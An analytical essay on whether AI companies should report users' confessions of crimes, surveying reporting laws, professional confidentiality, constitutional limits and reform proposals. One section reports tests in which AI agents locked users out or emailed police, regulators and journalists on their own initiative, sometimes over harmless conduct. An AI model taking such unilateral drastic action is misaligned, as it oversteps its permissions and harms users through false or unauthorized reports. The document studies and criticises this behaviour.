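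This duty is almost the reverse of OpenAI's general test. A provider must report an apparent offence that has already happened, but may choose whether to report one that someone is only planning. A user who uploads an illegal image has already committed the offence when the company finds out, and the company must report it even if no one seems to be in immediate danger.

Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) far outnumber other kinds of reports. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 for every request for chat content it received from governments. OpenAI explains that the reports may contain the illegal material and details of the user and victim, and that NCMEC reviews them and sends them to the police. Several reports can concern the same user, so the figure isn't a count of offenders.

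Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same period. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from software that recognizes new abuse images. Only 193 were in the category for grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child.

Mandatory reporting of illegal files is workable largely because of hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A match is strong evidence that the file is illegal, so no one has to guess what the user meant. A message like "I've scrubbed the whole room" can't be checked this way, so someone has to interpret it.

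The duty also doesn't cover every confession of child abuse. If a user wrote that he had abused a child years ago, without mentioning any images, trafficking or online enticement, section 2258A would generally not require a report. OpenAI says it reports child endangerment as well as abuse material, so it might report him anyway, particularly if he still had access to children.

Section 2258A doesn't require providers to search for offences, which protects privacy to some extent and also helps prosecutors. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a defendant could argue that a company forced to search had become the government's agent. Because providers choose to scan, courts have generally treated their scans as private searches.

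The European Union imposes a broader duty. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for users must tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty applies whether the crime "has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place". The driver's confession seems to fit this description, but the thief's doesn't, because a theft from an employer rarely threatens anyone's life.

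It is hard to decide which parts of a chatbot count as storing content for users. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act for "certain features" of Claude.ai, which implies that it doesn't think the Act covers all of them. If Article 18 applies to private chats, a provider that learns of a past stabbing in Europe may have to report it, even though the same confession in the United States would create no duty to do so.

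### When a model contacts the authorities itself

In all the reporting described so far, either a person decides whether to report or a company sets up a system to decide. An agent that can send email could contact the police without either. Anthropic tells users in its July privacy policy that Claude's responses may have effects outside Anthropic's services, such as sending communications, depending on the permissions they grant.

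Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When the model could run commands on a computer and had instructions to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently did something drastic, such as locking users out of a system or emailing the police and journalists. In one example, the model was working for a fictional drug company and found signs that the company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial, so it reported the fraud to US regulators.

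Many people concluded that Claude would call the police on ordinary users. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the behaviour appeared in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. His reply is reassuring about ordinary chats, where the model can only write back, but less so about agents, because companies increasingly give them email accounts and broad instructions.

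Other researchers found that models from several companies would do this. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues gave agents evidence of misconduct during ordinary work. Agents reported to outsiders substantially more often when they were instructed to act morally. They did so less often when the task was more complex, when they had extra tools, or when a detailed workflow gave them other obvious things to do. A model's tendency to report therefore varies with the situation, and a test with two emails and one dramatic document may exaggerate how often the model would report in a busy office.

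Anthropic released Petri, an automated testing tool, in October 2025. In a Petri trial of 14 models with 111 starting scenarios, some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to signs of a scandal, such as secret documents and nervous executives, without checking whether anyone had done anything wrong. An agent could likewise mistake a user's message about scrubbing a room for evidence of a crime.

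Even rare mistakes would add up. In a hypothetical case where agents handled 10 million tasks a day and one in a million led to a false report, police would receive 10 false reports a day, or 3,650 a year. A provider's staff would at least have a chance to catch such errors before making a report, but an agent acting alone might send the email before anyone knew about the suspicion.

The experiments mostly involve companies committing fraud or endangering the public. They are a weak guide to how an agent would treat a private user who confesses to a crime, especially one who is also giving it instructions. Researchers could test this by giving an agent an email account and comparing how it responds to a message like the driver's and one like the thief's.

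Anthropic and OpenAI have both told their models not to report people on their own initiative. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after trying everything else. But Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that an authorized person has set up for it.

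OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec took a similar position. It barred models from treating the role of "enforcer of laws or morality", for example through whistleblowing, as a goal in itself. The October 2026 revision starts from faithfulness to what people intend, which suggests the same position.

Under these rules, an agent can do more than stay silent when the driver refuses to ring for an ambulance. If it can make calls, it can ask, "Shall I call them for you and give them the location?" A driver too frightened to speak to a dispatcher may still say yes, and the agent would then have the driver's permission to call.

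## Whether completed crimes should be reported

Suppose the driver refuses every offer of help, and a cyclist finds the man dead the next morning. Nobody is in danger now, so OpenAI's test for contacting the police no longer applies. But the company has a written confession to a fatal hit-and-run, while the police may have only some broken glass. Many people would expect the company to hand the confession over.

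### The case for reporting

The argument has three premises:

- People who commit serious crimes should answer for them.
- The provider has evidence that the police and the victim's family lack.
- Telling the police costs little next to the victim's claim to justice.

Few people would reject the first premise for a killing or a rape. It is less convincing for the thief, whose old employer might prefer a quiet repayment to a trial, and it fails when the law is unjust, as with laws that punish gay sex. The argument therefore supports reporting only serious crimes that have a victim.

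The second premise is true less often than it seems. Police were already investigating Ryan Schaefer, Darron Lee and Jonathan Rinderknecht when they read the men's chats. A provider's report would add most when nobody suspects the user, but those cases also have the least outside evidence of whether the confession is true.

The third premise also depends on whether the confession is true. Reporting a true confession takes some staff time and exposes a secret the user had little right to keep from the victim, but reporting a false one may lead the police to question or arrest an innocent person.

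A conflict of interest is also a reason not to leave the decision to the company. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, said the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect badly on its technology. Marple was discussing threats, but past crimes create the same conflict. A report on Schaefer, for example, would have shown the police that ChatGPT had advised him to stay low key and keep away from the scene.

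### The case against reporting

Even an outright confession can be weak evidence. More than 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. American courts generally won't convict anyone on an out-of-court confession without some independent evidence.

AI companies are badly placed to find such evidence. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab points out that the companies see only fragments of language, without the psychiatric history, criminal record or access to weapons that a professional would consider. Diab is writing about predicting violence. His objection is somewhat weaker for past crimes because, unlike with a prediction, the police can check what happened, such as whether a man died on a particular road last night.

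Users also rely on confidentiality. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) reports that people tend to treat conversations with chatbots like a diary or a talk with a friend. Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, replied that companies already monitor these conversations. They do, but a provider's statement that it contacts the police about imminent danger leads users to think it otherwise won't. The provider could change its policy and tell everyone clearly, though applying the new policy to confessions people had already typed would be unfair.

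The most serious objection is that fear of reports would stop people seeking help. If the driver expects a report, they may never ask "What do I do?", and the assistant can't tell them to call an ambulance. Fear of the police already stops some people from calling 911 about an overdose. But Schaefer confessed without any promise of secrecy, so people who are drunk or panicking may not think about reports. The policy would probably deter careful people more, including innocent people who want to discuss disturbing thoughts. Nobody has measured how many people it would deter from seeking help or how many crimes it would help solve.

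### The cost in false reports

Under the invented figures used earlier, 100,000 messages like the one about the scrubbed room produce 90 true flags and about 2,000 false ones. A provider that received that many every week and reported every flag would report more than 100,000 innocent people a year. The police would struggle to investigate them all. Mike German, a former FBI agent quoted by The Star, warned that police can do little with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable".

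A much narrower rule would be to report only homicides, and only if something outside the conversation supports the confession. Working out its effect takes four more assumptions:

- Ten of the 100 serious crimes behind these messages are homicides, and the detector flags nine of them.
- In six of those nine conversations, the user gives a name, place or date that matches a known death or disappearance.
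- Two of the 1,998 innocent flagged users also give details that match one.
- Nobody who committed a different serious crime gives such details.

| Rule | Genuine reports | False reports | Share genuine | Serious crimes missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flag | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 10 |
| Report every flag that passes human review, as assumed earlier | 81 | about 100 | about 45% | 19 |
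| Report only corroborated homicides | 6 | 2 | 75% | 94 |
| The same, but 20 innocent users match a real case | 6 | 20 | 23% | 94 |

The narrow rule cuts false reports from about 2,000 to two. It also misses nearly all the serious crimes, including four of the ten homicides, so it helps victims much less than we would expect from the original argument. That loss seems acceptable, since the police can still solve those crimes in the usual ways.

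The last row shows why matching published details is weak corroboration. A fan of true-crime podcasts may write a first-person story about a real murder and get every published detail right. Details the police have kept secret would be much better evidence, but the provider doesn't know them.

The provider could avoid this problem by telling the police what a user has claimed without saying who claimed it. If the claim matches facts that only the killer would know, the police can ask a judge for a warrant to identify the user. If it doesn't, the user, who may be a novelist or podcast fan, is never identified or contacted. US law would probably have to change first, because the Stored Communications Act limits voluntary disclosure of a message's substance as well as its exact words.

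### What therapists and lawyers keep secret

Professionals who hear confessions have long faced this problem. The best-known American case concerns Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital who told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a likely victim if they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

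Most states followed California in some form. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require them to.

The duty set out in the Tarasoff ruling exists to protect people from attacks that haven't happened yet. If Poddar, the patient in that case, had first mentioned Tarasoff a week after killing her, the ruling would not have required his doctors to tell anyone, unless he seemed likely to attack somebody else. The ruling is therefore a good model for AI providers when a user is planning a murder, but it gives them almost no guidance when a user confesses to a past murder.

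Lawyers have a similar rule. Rule 1.6(b)(1) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules lets a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The danger can come from something the client has already done. The official comment gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. A client's admission to a murder that endangers nobody else stays secret.

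This secrecy can be terrible for a victim's family. In 1973, Robert Garrow, whom New York had charged with one murder, told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had killed other people, and described where two of the bodies were. The lawyers found and photographed the bodies but told nobody, even when the father of one victim came to Armani for help. Garrow revealed the killings at his trial in 1974, and a grand jury then indicted Belge under health laws that require a decent burial and the reporting of certain deaths. In *People v. Belge* (1975), a county court dismissed the charges because Belge had a duty of confidentiality. An appeal court agreed, but warned that lawyers must also observe basic standards of decency.

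Alton Logan suffered more directly from lawyers' silence. A court sentenced him to life in prison for the 1982 murder of a security guard at a Chicago McDonald's. Andrew Wilson had told his own lawyers, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, that he was the killer. They wrote this down in a sworn statement, locked it in a box and got Wilson's permission to reveal it after his death. Wilson died in 2007, and Logan left prison the next year, after 26 years.

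Many people, including some lawyers, find that outcome intolerable. Massachusetts has changed its version of Rule 1.6 to let lawyers reveal confidential information to prevent a wrongful execution or imprisonment. But without confidentiality, Wilson might never have confessed to his lawyers, and then nobody could have freed Logan even in 2008.

### Clergy and child-abuse reports

The Catholic Church has a stricter rule of confidentiality than the legal profession. A priest may never reveal what someone says in confession, even to save a life, and is excommunicated if he directly breaks this rule, though he can urge a murderer to go to the police.

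American law mostly protects the confidentiality of religious confession, though lawmakers have challenged it over child abuse. Many states require clergy to report suspected abuse but exempt what they hear in confession. Washington State passed a law without that exemption in 2025. A federal judge blocked the state from applying the law to confession, and the state later agreed not to do so.

Child-abuse reporting laws are the clearest case in which people must report past crimes. Every US state requires some professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report abuse if they reasonably suspect it, and much of what they report has already happened. Still, these laws exist mainly to protect children. The abuser often lives with the child and may well do it again, and a small child can't call the police. States disagree about whether a therapist must report abuse that an adult patient suffered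 decades ago, partly because it is less clear whom the report would protect.

Most states also require doctors to report gunshot wounds. The doctor has seen the injury, just as a teacher may have seen a bruise, but an AI provider usually has only the user's words.

### Why silence is rarely a crime

The law seldom requires ordinary people to report a past crime. The closest US federal law comes to such a duty is misprision of felony, which carries up to three years in prison. The statute applies to someone who knows that another person has committed a federal felony, "conceals" it and doesn't report it as soon as possible. Courts read "conceals" as requiring an active step, such as hiding evidence or lying to an investigator, so keeping quiet doesn't by itself violate the statute.

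A provider that stores the driver's confession and does nothing is therefore very unlikely to commit misprision. Most hit-and-runs are also state crimes, which the federal offense doesn't cover. Deleting the chat under the provider's normal 30-day schedule probably wouldn't count as misprision either. An employee who found a confession to a federal crime and deleted it to keep it from the police would be at much greater legal risk.

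A few places are stricter. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, with exceptions for privileged conversations and some other cases. Texas requires people who see a felony that may have caused death or serious injury to report it, unless someone already has or reporting would put them in danger. England abolished a similar offence, misprision of felony, in 1967, but Northern Ireland still requires people to pass on information about serious offences unless they have a reasonable excuse. Even there, a company would have to know or believe that a crime had happened, and a flag with a 4.3% chance of being right isn't enough for that.

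There are good reasons for the reluctance to punish silence. A general duty to report crimes would turn relatives into informers, punish witnesses who are frightened of the offender, and encourage people to report every suspicion to protect themselves. A large company has no family loyalty and little to fear from a hit-and-run driver, so only the concern about excessive reporting fully applies to it.

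### Is an assistant like any of these people?

People tell assistants the kinds of things they tell therapists, but an assistant isn't a trained person who owes them secrecy. Lior thinks this makes a duty to warn easier to justify for AI firms than for therapists, since norms of confidentiality are weaker for software. But a therapist's duty to warn doesn't cover past crimes, and removing confidentiality doesn't create a duty to report them. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo likewise allows an exception to confidentiality only for pending harm.

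The comparison with lawyers is weaker still. Lawyers keep murderers' secrets because defendants need someone who can argue their case. A provider doesn't defend its users in court, so it can't give that reason for staying silent about Logan.

A friend may be a better comparison. If the driver told a friend about the dead man, the friend would generally be free to go to the police, and many people would think they should. But the friend knows the driver's voice and sense of humour, may have seen the dent, and is deciding about one person, whereas a provider sets a policy for millions of people it has never met.

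An AI company's position is closest to a bank's, in that both use software to look for trouble among enormous numbers of customers. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and Marple proposed that AI companies be required to file similar reports. But a suspicious transfer may itself be part of the crime, and the bank has a reliable record that it happened. The AI company has a reliable record only of what the user typed, which may be fiction.

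None of these comparisons supports routinely reporting past crimes. The strongest, with child-abuse reporting, supports reporting a past crime when it is good evidence of present danger.

### Could a provider become an arm of the state?

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, rejected Marple's idea on constitutional grounds. He told The Star's source newspaper that a legal duty might turn companies into government agents and their investigations into unreasonable searches. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting for themselves.

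In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The US Supreme Court held that federal agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already found. By the same reasoning, if a company's reviewer reads a confession for the company's own purposes and reports it, the police can probably read the same messages without a warrant.

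The result changes if the government is behind the search. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned regulations that required railways to test employees for drugs in some situations and allowed it in others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear it wanted the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, but a defendant could use its reasoning about what counts as a government search to challenge a law that pushed AI companies to search for confessions. If the defendant won, the court might exclude the confession, and the reporting law would have helped a guilty person escape conviction.

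Zadig's objection is strong against a duty to search and weaker against a duty to report what staff have already found. The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material doesn't require companies to search for it, and it has mostly survived such challenges. But it also matters whether a person has reviewed the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them. If only software had read the driver's message, a defence lawyer could argue that the police needed a warrant to read it.

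A separate reporting centre wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), another appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a private non-profit that receives providers' reports, was nonetheless a government body or agent. So if a centre for reports of violence opened messages that no company employee had read, it might be conducting a government search.

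Limiting the duty to what a company already knows also has a drawback, because a company could avoid reporting by not looking. Lior recognizes this incentive but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse once the danger is clear.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has come closest to legislating after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but its bill would not require companies to notify the police about violence. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, would create a Digital Safety Commission. Section 17 would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone "will commit" an act causing another person's death or serious injury.

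This wording covers only future acts. It excludes the thief and the confessed murderer, and may even exclude the driver while the man is still alive in the road. The driver has already done the thing that put the man in danger, so the guidelines would apply only if the commission treated leaving him there as a further act. The emergency exception in US law is better on this point because it applies when someone is in danger, whether or not anyone will commit a further act.

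Section 58 of the bill would require a chatbot operator to tell the commission what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police, and how many notifications it has made. The count would cover only suspected future violence, so it wouldn't show how often a company reports past crimes.

Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause death or serious injury, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. This could help someone who confesses and writes "I can't live with what I did", provided the person contacts the service and doesn't just lose the conversation.

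British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the online safety bill didn't require violent content to be reported to the police, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Marc Miller, the responsible minister, told her that his government preferred guidelines. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called for enforceable expectations about reporting "credible threats of violence or plans for harm", wording that doesn't cover past crimes either.

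Other critics think the bill will cause too much reporting. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues in an Epoch Times article that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to pass private chats to the police. Neilson may overstate the pressure, since the bill doesn't require chatbot operators to notify the police. But a company that has to publish how many times it notified the police may not want to report that it never did so if there is another shooting.

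The bill can still be amended. By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can reject any amendment. If the bill passes, the new regulator will probably take 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), so guidelines are unlikely before the middle of 2028.

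### Other proposals

Diab opposes a reporting duty mainly because it would give companies an incentive to report anything ambiguous. The police, who already struggle with large volumes of digital evidence, would then have to sort real threats from false ones. Some commentators have suggested a compromise in which companies would report to an independent body of trained threat assessors, which would decide what to pass on, as Canada's financial intelligence agency does with banks' reports. But Diab thinks the assessors would still be working from fragments of conversation, and companies would still have to scan everyone's chats to supply them. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and mental health experts.

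An independent body would be more useful for past crimes than for threats, because there may be nothing to check a threat against. The body's staff could compare a confession with police files, including details never made public, and discard it if nothing matched.

Heather Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a Minnesota law journal, argues that providers should have a duty to report serious threats. She thinks current US law leaves the public "vulnerable to the whims of providers" because it allows them to report emergencies but doesn't require it. Her model is the reporting system for child abuse material. Providers would send serious threats to a tipline, experts would decide which ones to give the police, and nobody would have to search for threats. Companies would no longer have to make the hardest decisions, but the experts would still have to deal with false positives,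 and a company that feared a fine would probably send them far too many cases.

The other proposals differ mostly in how much they let the company decide. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a New York University plan that would require providers to publish and follow a policy on violent planning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (April 2026) analyzes a bill that would suspend some conversations until a human moderator had reviewed them. The moderator could then notify the authorities but wouldn't have to.

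| Proposal or law | What it covers | Past crimes? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 (House of Commons of Canada) | Suspected risk of a future killing or serious injury | No |
| Tipline (Van Dort) | Credible threats of serious, imminent harm | No |
| Escalation policy (Social Science Research Council) | Credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence | No |
| AB 1988, California | A user's intent or desire to harm themselves or others | No |
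| Suspicious-activity reports (Marple) | Activity possibly linked to crime, on the model of banking | Probably, if the copy is faithful |
| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, already in force | Suspected offences that threaten life or safety | Yes |

Marple's proposal probably covers completed crimes, because banks report transactions that customers have already made. It would also produce a great many reports. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

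Article 18 is the only existing law in the table, and it may soon matter more. It applies to a "provider of hosting services", as quoted in *Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act* by Germany's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt. Lorente and Gardhouse argue in *Between search and platform* (2026) that ChatGPT fits this description. The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as the Law Society of Ireland reports in *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), but lawyers disagree about whether search engines are hosting services. The Commission has also consulted on which offences Article 18 covers. Europe could therefore end up with a duty to report the driver without legislators having debated confessions to a chatbot.

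### An innocent prisoner, a missing body and a serial offender

A blanket rule against reporting past crimes would be hard to defend in three situations.

In the first case, a user writes, "A man is serving life for a murder I committed." A report could end the man's imprisonment, which is a continuing harm, as well as punish the user. The assistant should first urge the user to see a lawyer, who may be able to negotiate terms or at least get the user's permission to disclose the confession later. If the user refuses, the provider should be able to report it, for the same reason that the Massachusetts rule allows lawyers to.

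If a user confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison, reporting it should require more than the bare claim, because a friend of the prisoner could open an account and type a false confession. A confession would be much more convincing if it included a fact that never came out at the trial. US law is also an obstacle, because it restricts when companies can disclose users' messages. Its emergency exception would probably cover a prisoner who is about to be executed, but not one who faces another 26 years in prison.

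In the second situation, a user reveals where a missing person's body is. The family has a strong claim to know. English law gives that claim some weight, since the Parole Board must consider, before deciding on release, a murderer's refusal to reveal where the victim's remains are. But nobody's life is at stake unless the missing person might still be alive, in which case the provider should treat the disclosure as an emergency.

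Reporting the location without the name suits this case well, because the police can search and, if they find nothing, no innocent user gets a visit. But it would be dishonest to call this anonymous. Once the police find a body, they will want to know who sent them there, and a judge will almost certainly give them a warrant. A frightened user who understood this might not reveal the location, and the family would be left without an answer. An assistant could also tell users that a lawyer can sometimes pass on a location without revealing the client's name. That would give users a reason to share the location, and the family would still learn it.

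The third user describes attacking several strangers, most recently last month, and shows no sign of stopping. This case might not meet OpenAI's test, because the user states no plan, or the lawyer's standard of "reasonably certain" harm. But a pattern of recent attacks is better evidence of danger than many threats are, because it shows that the person is willing and able to attack people, whereas a threat may only express anger.

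A provider should therefore treat repeated violence as a sign of future danger even if the user mentions only the past. The danger depends on how recent the attacks were and whether the user can still reach potential victims. A sports coach who admits to abusing children and has training tomorrow poses a more immediate danger than someone who confesses to two assaults from the 1980s and now lives in a nursing home. Long lists of victims are also common in fiction and fantasy, so the provider should check whether any of the attacks really happened, but it shouldn't wait for certainty if the coach will be alone with a child in the morning.
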